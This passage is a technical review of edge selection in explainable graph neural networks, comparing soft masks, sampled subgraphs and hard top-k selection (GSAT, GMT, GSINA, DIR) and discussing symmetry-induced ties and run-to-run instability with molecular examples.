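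When predicting after training, most models drop the random number and use the plain scores as weights. Tai and colleagues give stability as the reason, since plain scores produce the same output on every pass. With random draws, all three bonds around the nitrogen would survive with a probability of 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.54, so nearly half of all passes would lose at least one of them, and the output could differ each time.

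The drawback is a mismatch between training and use, which Tai and colleagues also note. At a low temperature, the carbon–nitrogen bond has a weight near 1 in about 60% of training draws and near 0 in the other 40%. In use, its weight is always 0.60, a value the classifier almost never received in training.

### When the weights themselves are unfamiliar

This mismatch is worse for post-hoc explainers. GNNExplainer multiplies edges by numbers between 0 and 1, but the GNN it explains was usually trained on graphs whose edges all have weight 1. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on BA-2Motifs in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*. They trained a GNN on the ordinary graphs, then tested it with one weight for all motif edges and another for all the remaining edges. Accuracy stayed high only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, the GNN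 classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when they set the motif edges to 0.9 and the rest to 0.3, roughly the weights a good explanation should assign.

An explainer has to search this region because its size penalty pushes most weights towards 0. If the GNN's output is erratic there, the gradients that guide the search are unreliable. Unfamiliar weights may then cause a poor explanation, even if the GNN relies on the motif in the original graph.

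Their remedy, STORE, trains a substitute GNN that can handle weights. It first runs an ordinary explainer and keeps a generous number of top edges. It then makes weighted copies of the training graphs, drawing weights from a high range for the kept edges and a low range for the others. For example, if the two ranges have means 0.5 apart, the formulas give means of about 0.75 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The substitute trains on both the original and the weighted graphs. The explainer then runs again on the substitute, and the cycle repeats with smaller subgraphs for at most three rounds. Chen and colleagues report better explanations on five benchmark datasets.

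But STORE explains the substitute, which may use different evidence from the original GNN. A proof that the two share an explanation assumes that both are close to the best possible accuracy, that each graph has a unique explanation, and that adding to a graph never changes its explanation. The last two assumptions can conflict when the label is mutagenicity. If either an NO2 or an NH2 group is enough for the label, the explanation for nitrobenzene is its NO2 group, and the explanation for aniline, a benzene ring with an NH2 group, is its NH2 group. Nitroaniline contains both molecules' graphs, so its explanation would have to be the NO2 group alone and also the NH2 group alone.

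Subgraph-selecting GNNs are better suited to predicting from weighted graphs because their classifiers train with weights from the start. They still have the smaller mismatch between random and fixed weights, and even a classifier that handles both kinds smoothly can treat them very differently.

### The average graph and the average prediction

If a score is the probability of keeping an edge, a natural prediction for the whole graph is the average of the classifier's predictions over all possible subgraphs, with each subgraph weighted by its probability. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, call this the subgraph multilinear extension:

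F = Σ_S f(S) × Π_(e in S) p_e × Π_(e not in S) (1 − p_e) = E[f(S)]

In this formula, f is the classifier, S runs over all the subgraphs that deleting edges can produce, and p_e is the score of edge e. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, so it has 2⁹ = 512 such subgraphs. A graph with 50 edges has about 10¹⁵, far too many to evaluate one by one.

A soft mask replaces this sum with a single pass. The weighted graph is the average of all the subgraphs, because an edge present with probability 0.6 has an average weight of 0.6. The model therefore computes f(E[S]), the prediction for the average graph, whereas the formula uses E[f(S)], the average prediction.

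The weighted graph and the average over sampled graphs give different results when a signal crosses the same edge twice. Suppose a nitrogen–oxygen bond has a score of 0.5, and a signal goes from the nitrogen to the oxygen in the first layer and back in the second. In the weighted graph, each crossing halves the signal, so 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of it returns. The whole signal returns in the half of the sampled graphs that contain the bond, and none returns in the other half, so the average is 0.5.

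| Score of the edge | Returned signal in the weighted graph | Average over sampled graphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A signal that crosses two different bonds with scores of 0.5 causes no such error, because the weighted graph passes on 0.25 of it and both bonds are present in a quarter of the sampled graphs. In a GNN without nonlinear functions, the whole discrepancy comes from signals that cross the same bond more than once. This is unavoidable with two or more layers, since neighbours send messages back and forth. Chen and colleagues prove that a linear GNN of this kind cannot reproduce the average prediction if any score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The difference is largest at a score of 0.5, the score that GSAT's penalty gives unhelpful edges on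 BA-2Motifs and MUTAG.

Nonlinear functions also introduce errors. Suppose a classifier adds the weights of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, so that it responds only when both bonds are present. If both weights are 0.5, it outputs 0. If each bond is instead sampled independently with probability 0.5, both are present a quarter of the time, so the average output is 0.25. Chen and colleagues found that the discrepancy for GSAT grew as the number of layers increased from one to five.

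This discrepancy does not in itself make a GSAT explanation wrong. In use, a GSAT model computes a single pass, not the average prediction, and a user may only want to know what influenced that pass. But the discrepancy undermines the reading of scores as probabilities, on which GSAT's penalty is based. For example, an edge with a score of 0.5 does not have half the effect of an edge that is certain to stay.

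### Replacing the scores with random ones

Chen and colleagues measure how much a prediction depends on the scores by replacing them with random ones. They draw new numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the extractor's raw numbers, then turn them into scores with the sigmoid. The new scores are about as large overall as the old ones but are assigned to edges at random. Counterfactual fidelity is the average distance between the old and new class probabilities over many draws. With two classes, if the probability of "mutagenic" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the distance is 0.3.

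On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's counterfactual fidelity was two to three times lower than that of a simulated multilinear extension, which averaged predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. With other distance measures, it was up to about ten times lower. In the same paper, GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs was 98.9, so its scores ranked the motif edges almost perfectly, but its predictions depended comparatively little on those scores. This would be expected if much of the information reached the classifier regardless of the scores.

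The comparison is limited because the simulated target comes from a separately trained model, so differences in training also affect the ratio. In addition, a large change in the output does not prove that the model relied on the right edges, since random weights may change a classifier's output greatly just because they differ from its training inputs.

The theory behind the measure does not show that a model highlights relevant edges. Chen and colleagues prove that if a model's class probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, and the true probabilities for two graphs differ by at least δ, then its predictions for the two graphs differ by at least δ − 2ε. With δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, this minimum is 0.6. The proof uses only the accuracy of the probabilities, so it also holds for an ordinary GNN with no extractor and for a model that highlights irrelevant edges but predicts well by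 other means.

### GMT: sampling subgraphs instead of averaging them

Chen and colleagues built two versions of a model, GMT (Graph Multilinear neT), to bring the prediction closer to the average over subgraphs.

GMT-lin applies the scores in only one layer, usually the first, and leaves all edges at full weight in the others. A signal that crosses a bond twice then shrinks only once, so a score of 0.5 leaves half of it, as the average requires. But in the unweighted layers, the ring in nitrobenzene still exchanges messages with the nitro group at full strength, whatever the scores are.

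GMT-sam draws random subgraphs, with each edge either present or absent, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. With 100 subgraphs, the typical sampling error in a class probability is at most 0.05. Sampling mainly slows training. With 100 subgraphs, one pass through BA-2Motifs took 6.3 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for GSAT. More subgraphs can also make training worse, because the scores can all settle at GSAT's resting value r, which makes their ranking meaningless. In runs without safeguards, counterfactual fidelity first rose and then fell. Remedies include starting with a single subgraph per graph or a higher r.

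The table gives the motif AUC on Spurious-Motif for models that all use GIN, a standard GNN. A higher b means a stronger shortcut in the training data.

| b | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.5 ± 4.5 | 76.1 ± 6.4 | 85.5 ± 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 73.0 ± 6.4 | 76.5 ± 5.6 | 84.7 ± 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 65.3 ± 4.4 | 80.6 ± 2.6 | 73.5 ± 5.3 |

At b = 0.5, sampling raised the AUC by 11 points and nearly halved the variation between seeds. The gain is 7 points when measured against the 78.5 that Miao and colleagues had reported for GSAT at this setting. With PNA, a different GNN, GMT-sam scored 88.3, 86.6 and 85.3 at the three settings. DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the edges, scored 85.9, 83.1 and 85.1 with the same GNN, so sampling had little advantage over DIR when the shortcut was strongest.

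Better rankings did not automatically bring better predictions. At b = 0.5, GSAT classified 47.5% of the test graphs correctly and GMT-sam 46.9%. The accuracy that Chen and colleagues report as their main result, 60.1%, came after a second stage of training. They froze the extractor and trained a new classifier on its scores, which also removed the need to sample at prediction time. They tried several ways of passing the scores on:

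| Model and classifier | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, original classifier | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| GMT-sam, original classifier | 46.9 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
| GMT-sam, new classifier, plain scores | 47.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 |
| GMT-sam, new classifier, highest scores set to 1 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| GMT-sam, new classifier, lowest scores set to 0 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

These are percentages of test graphs classified correctly, with standard deviations of about two to six points. Retraining on the plain scores gained less than one point at b = 0.5 and lowered accuracy at the other two settings. The larger gains came from setting the lowest scores to 0, although at b = 0.5 this barely changed the AUC (84.7 with plain scores, 85.5 with the lowest set to 0). The extractor had already ranked the motif edges well, but the classifier did little better than GSAT's as long as the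 other edges kept some weight. The new classifier had most likely learned to use the base through its low-weight edges, which would not help on the test graphs, where base and motif are paired at random.

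## Hard top-k: keeping a fixed number of edges

Chen and colleagues set GMT's lowest scores to 0 only after training the extractor. Models with hard top-k selection, such as DIR and CIGA, delete the low-scoring edges during both training and use. The classifier therefore never receives most of the graph, and a user knows how many edges to expect in the explanation. But a slight change in a score can change the selection abruptly, and the model has no basis for choosing between edges with equal scores.

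### The algorithm

For each graph, a hard top-k model takes four steps:

1. The extractor scores every edge.
2. The model sorts the edges by score and works out k, which is either a constant or a fixed share of the graph's edges, rounded to a whole number.
3. It keeps the first k edges and deletes the rest, together with any node that has no edge left.
4. The classifier runs message passing on the remaining graph and combines the lists of the remaining nodes.

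For nitrobenzene, keeping one third of the edges gives k = 3 and leaves the three bonds around the nitrogen. Five ring carbons disappear along with the six ring bonds, so the classifier can no longer count those carbons as it could under a soft mask.

DIR and CIGA keep a share of the edges because graphs differ in size, but a motif does not grow with the graph around it. In the version of Spurious-Motif that Miao and colleagues used, graphs average 35 edges in training and 131 in testing. A 25% share keeps about 9 edges in training and 33 in testing, while a "house" has six edges in both. Some shares are also so large that the explanation rules out very little. *Improving Subgraph Extraction for Graph Invariant Learning via Graph Sinkhorn Attention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists the shares it took from CIGA as 25% on Spurious-Motif and 80% on the molecules of DrugOOD, a drug-discovery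 benchmark.

### Training through the cut

If four edges have scores of 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10 and k is 2, the model keeps the first two. Raising the third score to 0.515 doesn't change the selection, so the loss stays the same and the gradient for that score is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust it. When the score passes 0.52, the third edge replaces the second and the loss jumps, but gradient descent can't use the jump because the gradient is undefined there.

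DIR and CIGA avoid this problem by multiplying the messages on the kept edges by their scores. The loss then varies smoothly with the scores of 0.90 and 0.52, but the other two scores still have no direct effect on it. They change only because one network scores all the edges, so an update that changes the kept edges' scores also changes the others. So an informative edge that starts with a low score may remain unselected throughout training. The final selection would then depend on the starting weights, and therefore on the random seed.

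The straight-through step used with sampled masks also works here, and it sends a gradient to every edge. It gives each edge the weight

weight = b + s − stop(s)

where b is 1 for a kept edge and 0 for a deleted one, s is the score, and stop(s) is the same number treated as a constant. In the prediction, s and stop(s) cancel. In the gradient, only s varies, so all four scores receive a signal. For the third edge, the signal is the change in loss if its weight rose slightly above 0. The gradient ignores the second edge, which would have to leave if the third came in.

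To pass a gradient to a deleted edge, the software has to keep that edge in its list with a weight of 0, which is not quite equivalent to deleting it. *GInX-Eval* (2023) compares the two methods on MUTAG by removing 90% of the edges, using the ground-truth motif to determine which are important, and then fine-tuning the GNN on what is left. Accuracy fell by 28% when the edges were deleted, but by only 10% when they stayed in the list with zero weight. Zero-weight edges may still leak information through averaging. If a layer averages the messages from a nitrogen atom's three neighbours and two have zero weight, it still divides by three, so the result depends on the original number of neighbours.

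A third approach adds random noise to the scores before selection, so that lower-ranked edges are sometimes selected. The usual choice is Gumbel noise, −ln(−ln U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the model adds this noise to the four scores above, the third edge outranks the second in 49.8% of draws, and the fourth outranks the second in 40%. GMT-sam, the sampling model of Chen and colleagues, combines such noise with straight-through gradients, but it keeps or drops each edge independently, so the number of edges varies from draw to draw.

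### A soft version of top-k

Yan and colleagues replace the hard cut with a smooth one in their model, GSINA (Graph Sinkhorn Attention). GSINA divides one unit per edge between two bins, "keep" and "drop", so that the keep bin receives k units in total. The penalty for putting an edge in the keep bin is the difference between its score and the highest score in the graph, and the penalty for the drop bin is the difference between its score and the lowest. Minimizing the total penalty alone would give exactly hard top-k. GSINA also rewards splitting edges between the bins, and a temperature τ sets the strength of that reward.

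The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this problem by repeated rescaling. It starts from exp(−cost/τ) for every edge and bin, scales each bin to its required total, scales each edge's two shares to add up to 1, and repeats. GSINA does this ten times. With only two bins, a little algebra gives the result that the repetitions approach:

weight of edge i = σ((2s_i − c)/τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid, and c is the number that makes the weights in the graph add up to k. GSINA's weights are therefore an ordinary soft mask with a moving threshold, so when one edge gains weight, the others must lose some.

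GSINA first rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it did this for the four example edges alone, with k = 2, the weights would be:

| Selection | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSINA, τ = 5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| GSINA, τ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| GSINA, τ = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Hard top-k | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

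Yan and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 5 on Spurious-Motif and chose 1, because accuracy fell towards both ends of the range. At a temperature of 1, the second and third edges each get a weight of about 0.5. The fourth edge keeps a weight of 0.05, so it can still leak information, as it would under a soft mask.

The GSINA paper argues that hard top-k discards information the classifier may need, passes gradients to only some of the edges, and cannot handle tasks with a label for every node, since a deleted node gets no prediction. The accuracy results give this some support. On a version of Spurious-Motif in which the node features also shift, GSINA classified 68.9% of the test graphs correctly at b = 0.9, against 54.3% for the better of two CIGA variants. But CIGA was slightly ahead at b = 0.33 on the version with only structural shifts (77.3% to 75.5%), and the two were within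 half a percentage point of each other on the DrugOOD molecules. CIGA also has different loss terms, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of soft edge selection.

GSINA's explanations matched the motifs less well than GSAT's. With GIN, its motif AUC on Spurious-Motif was 65.1, 60.8 and 55.9 at b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 78.5, 74.1 and 72.0 for GSAT. Yan and colleagues attribute this to top-k methods sorting edges into "in" and "out" and disregarding their relative ranking, which AUC depends on. This explanation is doubtful because the sigmoid in the formula above preserves order, so within a graph GSINA's weights rank the edges exactly as the extractor's scores do. If the ranking is poor, the extractor probably learned a poor one under the fixed budget.

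For some datasets, GSINA sets the total for a whole batch of graphs instead of for each graph. The share can then differ between graphs, but all the graphs in the batch have the same threshold c. At prediction time, a molecule's explanation could therefore change with the other molecules in its batch.

### Cutting a soft mask for display

Many papers also apply top-k to soft-mask models such as GSAT, whose classifiers receive every edge. The cut then affects only which edges are shown as the explanation, and whoever presents the explanation chooses k. For example, in their 2025 faithfulness tests, Azzolin and colleagues cut the soft masks at 30%, 60% and 90% of the graph and recorded the best of the three results.

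A subgraph cut out in this way may not support the model's prediction. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes a case where a post-hoc explainer found weighted subgraphs for one type of node, and cutting them to a fixed size changed the GNN's predicted label for 66% of them. The paper also objects to benchmarks that use the size of the ground-truth motif, because a real user would not know that size.

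Selecting by a score threshold avoids choosing k but doesn't fix the explanation's size. *BAGEL* (2022) keeps everything above the mean score. With this rule, GNNExplainer's explanations on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, had a size of 108 for one standard GNN and 39 for another.

Neither kind of cut guarantees that the selected edges are connected. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) takes the top edges from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and reports that the lack of connectivity lowers their measured input stability, because disconnected selections tend to agree less before and after a change to the graph. The paper compares them with methods that search only connected subgraphs, so part of those methods' advantage in stability comes from that restriction.

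### How far the scores can move

Suppose a small change to the input raises the third of the four scores from 0.51 to 0.53. A soft mask made of these scores changes by 0.02 in total, about 1% of their sum. Hard top-k with k = 2 switches from edges 1 and 2 to edges 1 and 3. The two selections share one edge out of three, a Jaccard overlap of 1/3. In GSINA at τ = 1, the third weight would go from 0.50 to 0.52.

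Showing a user only the top two edges of a soft mask exaggerates the change, because the classifier's input is almost the same as before. In a model with built-in top-k, the classifier receives a different graph, so its prediction may change too.

Let s_(k) be the score at rank k, s_(k+1) the next one down, and Δ the gap between them. If every score moves by less than Δ/2, the set of selected edges cannot change. A selected edge started at s_(k) or higher, so its new score is above s_(k) − Δ/2. An unselected edge started at s_(k+1) or lower, so its new score is below s_(k+1) + Δ/2. Both bounds equal the midpoint of the gap, so every selected edge still scores higher than every unselected one.

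| k | Scores on either side of the cut | Gap Δ | Set is safe if every score moves by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.51 and 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.205 |

With the same four scores, the selection is about 40 times as robust at k = 1 and k = 3 as at k = 2. A user can compute the gap from a single pass, and it would make sense to report it with any top-k explanation.

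A weaker guarantee holds for larger movements. If no score moves by more than ε, every selected edge that started more than 2ε above s_(k+1) stays selected. If m of the selected edges started within 2ε of s_(k+1), at most m edges can be replaced, and the overlap is at least (k − m)/(k + m). One swap therefore lowers the overlap much less in a large selection than in a selection of two. For k = 20 and m = 2, the bound is 18/22, or 0.82.

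The guarantee assumes that k stays the same. When k is a share of the edges, adding one edge can change k. With a share of 40%, rounded up, a molecule with 10 bonds gets k = 4 and one with 11 bonds gets k = 5. Attaching one more atom to the 10-bond molecule then limits the overlap to 4/5, even if no score changes.

Random sampling avoids this abrupt change. If a model keeps each edge independently with a probability equal to its score, the distribution over subgraphs changes gradually as the scores change. Tai and colleagues use a bound showing that the total variation between the old and new distributions is at most the sum of the changes in the scores. Raising the third score by 0.02 can therefore change the probability of any particular subgraph by at most 0.02. However, repeated passes can select different subgraphs even when the scores stay the same.

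### Equal scores from symmetry

When the gap is zero, the scores alone cannot determine the selection. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) show in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* that the structure of many graphs makes a zero gap unavoidable.

In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, two nitro groups sit at opposite corners of a benzene ring. Rotating the molecule by half a turn swaps the two groups and leaves the graph unchanged. A rearrangement of the nodes that preserves all features and edges is called an automorphism. Message passing uses only features and neighbours, so two atoms that an automorphism exchanges always get the same list of numbers. If the model treats a bond's two directions alike, the corresponding bonds also get the same score, whatever the model's weights. The training losses are the same whichever nitro group is selected, and here the extractor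 cannot score one above the other either. Azzolin and colleagues found that in the code they built on, the step meant to average a bond's two directions had no effect.

Edges that automorphisms can exchange form an orbit. If the model's input includes elements but not bond types, the 12 bonds of 1,4-dinitrobenzene fall into four orbits: the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds, the two carbon–nitrogen bonds, the four ring bonds next to them, and the two remaining ring bonds. Suppose this order runs from the highest score to the lowest. With k = 4, 6, 10 or 12, no orbit is split. With k = 2, only two of the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds are kept, and which two depends on the sorting routine. They may be both bonds of one nitro group or one bond from each. These are different inputs for the classifier, so in a model with built-in top-k even the prediction could depend on the order in which a file lists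 the bonds.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a general test. Hard top-k keeps every edge that scores above the edge at rank k, then fills the remaining places with edges tied at that score. A selection that respects the symmetry exists if and only if whole orbits of tied edges can fill those places exactly. They proved the underlying statement about orbits in the proof checker Lean, and the test agreed with direct checks of GNN outputs in all 21,298 cases they tried. They also proved that when no minimal explanation is symmetric, no method that respects the symmetry can return a single minimal subgraph.

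Most molecular graphs are symmetric. Xu and colleagues found a nontrivial automorphism in 93.4% of the molecules in Mutagenicity and in all 188 in the smaller MUTAG. The popular synthetic benchmarks happen not to reveal the problem. In BA-2Motifs, the "house" is attached to the base graph at a corner that its mirror symmetry would move, so the attachment breaks the symmetry.

To see the effect on explanations, they took the 25 molecules in MUTAG with two interchangeable nitro groups and applied post-hoc explainers to a trained GNN. Integrated Gradients, which derives scores from the network's gradients, gave both groups exactly the same total score. But in 6 of the 25 molecules, its top ten edges included only one of the groups. In all six, the GNN gave the same output for the mirror-image selection. The rate is uncertain with so few molecules (interval 11.5% to 43.4%), and it depends on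 k. At k = 3, the top edges included neither group in most molecules.

How software breaks a tie depends largely on incidental details of its implementation. PyTorch, the library that most of these models run on, has no documented order for equal values, and the order can differ between processors. GNNExplainer's original code applies a cut-off to the scores and keeps both tied edges, while the version in the widely used PyTorch Geometric library takes the top k and keeps one. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the edge lists, the top-k explanation changed for up to 10.6% of the symmetric graphs and for none of the others. Azzolin and colleagues had earlier noticed that their top-k routine sometimes returned the first of several tied edges and sometimes the last. This distorted their measurements, because the motif in synthetic datasets usually comes last in the list. They switched to a routine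 with a fixed order and shuffled each graph when loading it.

Tie-breaking also affects measured stability. Xu and colleagues took one set of scores and broke the ties in three ways:

| Rule for tied edges | Average Jaccard overlap between runs |
|---|---|
| Take whichever comes first in the edge list | 1.00 |
| Choose at random among the symmetric alternatives | 0.80 |
| Keep the whole orbit | 1.00 |

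The scores are the same in every row. In dinitrobenzene with k = 2, the difference would be larger still, because two random choices of two of the four bonds overlap by only 0.39 on average, whereas the first rule always gives 1. A perfect stability score may therefore only reflect that the software sorts the same list in the same way each time, so it does not show that the model favoured the selected edges over the others.

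But ties explain very little of the disagreement observed between runs. Among pairs of GNNExplainer runs that gave different explanations, only 0.4% differed by swapping symmetric parts. GNNExplainer optimises its scores separately on each run, and they usually don't come out equal. In one molecule, it gave two equivalent nitro groups total scores of 3.5 and 1.2. For subgraph-selecting GNNs with a fixed sorting order, ties should if anything raise seed stability, because training runs that produce the same tie resolve it the same way.

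Ties are probably more common in subgraph-selecting GNNs than these counts suggest. In 45.2% of the MUTAG molecules, Xu and colleagues found atoms that receive the same list of numbers even though no automorphism exchanges them. Gradient-based explainers can often distinguish such atoms, because an edge's gradient depends on every path through it. Integrated Gradients gave equal scores to only 20% of these pairs. But an extractor that scores an edge only from the lists of its two end nodes must give the same score to edges whose end nodes have matching lists. Because no symmetry connects these edges, choosing one over another can change the prediction.

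As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose adding whole orbits, in order of average score, until the selection has at least k edges. On MUTAG this added an average of 0.43 edges per explanation and took about a tenth of a millisecond per molecule. They tested it on displayed explanations. A model with built-in top-k would have to apply it before the classifier runs, and would no longer select exactly k edges.

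### Soft and hard selection compared

The main argument for hard top-k is that the k selected edges show a user every edge the classifier received. But the extractor still reads the whole graph, and the advantage depends on a suitable k. Too large a k adds irrelevant edges to the selection, while a very small k may lead the extractor to encode the label in its choice of edges.

There is a clear theoretical argument that hard top-k selection harms stability, but there appears to be no published experiment that switches one model between soft and hard top-k selection and measures how much the selected subgraphs vary. The closest is the 2025 experiment in which Azzolin and colleagues added hard scores to soft-mask models, but they measured accuracy and faithfulness, not stability. The effects were mixed on unfamiliar data too. For GSAT, tested on motifs attached to unfamiliar base graphs, hard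 scores raised accuracy from 75% to 86% but lowered faithfulness from 58 to 42. For LECI, another soft-mask model, tested on digits in unfamiliar colours, they raised accuracy from 26% to 34% and faithfulness from 48 to 57.

Comparisons between different models are only suggestive. Chen and colleagues report a motif AUC on MUTAG of 64.4 ± 28.8 for DIR and 99.4 ± 1.0 for GSAT. Since AUC cannot exceed 100, DIR's spread is possible only if at least one run ranked the motif edges worse than chance. This would be expected if early choices become fixed because deleted edges get no direct gradient, but DIR also differs from GSAT in its objective and in how it scores edges.

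Other results from the same comparison suggest the opposite. On Spurious-Motif, DIR's AUC varied less between seeds than GSAT's, with standard deviations of 1.3, 1.2 and 3.7 at the three values of b, compared with 4.5, 6.4 and 4.4 for GSAT. IB-subgraph, which does not use top-k, varied about as much on BA-2Motifs as DIR did on MUTAG. The results for GSINA are also mixed. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, its AUC varied more than GSAT's in two of six settings and less in the other four. These figures all measure agreement with the motif, not between runs. A direct test would train the same model with each selection rule from the same seeds and compare the selected edges at equal k.

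## Different training runs, different subgraphs

Training a subgraph-selecting GNN twice with different random seeds produces two different extractors. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training graphs and, in models such as GSAT, the random draws that decide which edges stay during training. These are unrelated to chemistry, so ideally both extractors would select the same bonds in nitrobenzene. Tai and colleagues compared explanations across seeds in their 2025 study of redundancy and found that the selections often differ.

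### Ten models of each type

The experiment used ten trained models each of GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT, giving 45 pairs to compare for each method. The datasets were BA-2Motifs, Benzene, Mutagenicity and 3MR (whose label indicates whether a molecule contains a three-membered ring). The measures were structural Hamming distance and AUC.

The same group's 2026 paper on self-consistency reports distances for SMGNN and GSAT on these datasets. The table follows a third-party summary of that paper by Tai and colleagues. "Averaged" means the mean of five models' scores. "Tuned" means the model had extra training that makes its explanation of its own selection match its explanation of the full graph.

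| Model | BA-2Motifs | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 10.44 | 16.06 | 12.65 |
| SMGNN, averaged | 4.99 | 8.55 | 6.21 |
| SMGNN, tuned | 3.48 | 7.19 | 2.51 |
| SMGNN, tuned and averaged | 1.52 | 4.14 | 1.44 |
| GSAT | 4.58 | 6.93 | 10.08 |
| GSAT, tuned | 2.73 | 2.32 | 2.38 |
| GSAT, tuned and averaged | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

The distance tends to grow with the number of edges in a graph, and software that stores each edge once per direction may count it twice. So the numbers are most useful for comparing models within a column.

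On BA-2Motifs, SMGNN had an AUC of 99.3 with a standard deviation of only 0.4, so nearly every run ranked the motif edges above the others. The distance between runs was still 10.44. Most of the difference must therefore come from edges outside the motif.

The seed can also affect the classifier. On BA-2Motifs, GAT's accuracy was 97.1 ± 8.7%, which is consistent with nine models at 100% and one at 71%. Its AUC varied by only 0.35 points, so the weak model apparently identified the motif as well as the others did. Tai and colleagues later retrained only the classifiers, on slightly corrected edge scores, and all ten models reached 100%.

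### Room for edges the prediction does not need

Tai and colleagues call redundancy the root cause of the disagreement. Every successful run finds the edges that the prediction needs. If the penalty on the selection is weak, the extractor can also give high scores to unnecessary edges. Nothing in the data favours one of these unnecessary edges over another, so the choice depends on the seed.

Suppose a graph has 25 edges, five of which form the motif, and the model selects ten. Two runs both find the motif and choose their other five edges at random from the remaining 20. On average, they agree on 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 of these extra edges. They then share 6.25 of the 13.75 edges that at least one of them selected, an overlap of about 0.45. Two runs that chose all ten edges at random from all 25 would have an overlap of about 0.25.

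The result depends on the number of selected edges:

| Edges selected | Edges shared, on average | Jaccard overlap | Structural Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.05 | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 0.45 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 20 | 16.25 | 0.68 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 0 |

A single unneeded edge lowers the overlap to 0.73. Beyond about 11 edges, the overlap rises again because the runs leave out fewer edges. AUC could be perfect in every row if the motif edges score highest within the selection.

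The case in the last row occurs in practice. GAT has no penalty on high scores, and when Tai and colleagues tuned it for self-consistency on Mutagenicity, the distance between seeds fell to 0.04 because all ten models selected nearly the whole molecule. The average edge score rose to 0.9999, and AUC dropped from 91.7 to 81.8.

### Why the penalty stays weak

Tai and colleagues argue that two features of ordinary training keep the penalty weak, although strengthening it is an obvious remedy. The first is that the same penalty strength applies to all graphs, even though they differ in size and content. A nitro group with its carbon–nitrogen bond has three bonds, which is a third of nitrobenzene's nine but only 5% of the bonds in a molecule with 60. If the penalty works like a limit of one third of the bonds, it allows exactly these three bonds in nitrobenzene but 17 extra bonds in the larger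 molecule. A limit of 5% would allow exactly three bonds in the larger molecule but less than half a bond in nitrobenzene.

SMGNN's penalty also affects single edges unevenly. It divides the total score by the number of edges, so dropping a bond completely lowers the penalty by β/9 in nitrobenzene but only β/60 in the larger molecule. The penalty on each unneeded bond is therefore nearly seven times weaker in the larger molecule, which has more of them.

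The other reason is how designers choose β. They usually train with several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set of labelled graphs held back from training. This procedure rules out penalties that are too strong but hardly distinguishes among weak ones. In Tai and colleagues' experiments with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, accuracy stayed at about 95–97% over a range of weak penalties, but fell to 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1. Selecting five motif edges can give the same accuracy as selecting those five plus ten others, and a larger selection is less likely to miss a motif edge. AUC may not differ either, because the motif edges can rank first in both cases.

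Results with different GNNs support the idea that training does little to determine the size of the selected subgraph. The table shows the average edge score on Mutagenicity and its standard deviation over ten seeds. GIN, GraphSAGE and GatedGCN are standard GNNs that differ in how they combine messages.

| Model | GIN | GraphSAGE | GatedGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
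| CAL | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| SMGNN | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.03 |

The average scores of GAT and CAL, which have no size penalty, fell by about two thirds when GraphSAGE replaced GIN, although their accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. SMGNN's size penalty kept its average score within a much narrower range.

But weak penalties cannot explain all the differences in stability. On Benzene, GSAT's average edge score was higher than SMGNN's (0.57 against 0.47), yet the distance between its runs was less than half of SMGNN's. This is probably because GSAT's penalty draws unhelpful edges towards the same resting score in every run. A stronger penalty did not always help. For GSAT on BA-2Motifs, Tai and colleagues later lowered β from 1 to 0.05 and got higher validation accuracy and better results overall. GSAT's penalty also pulls the motif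 edges towards the resting score, so too strong a penalty makes them harder to tell apart from the other edges.

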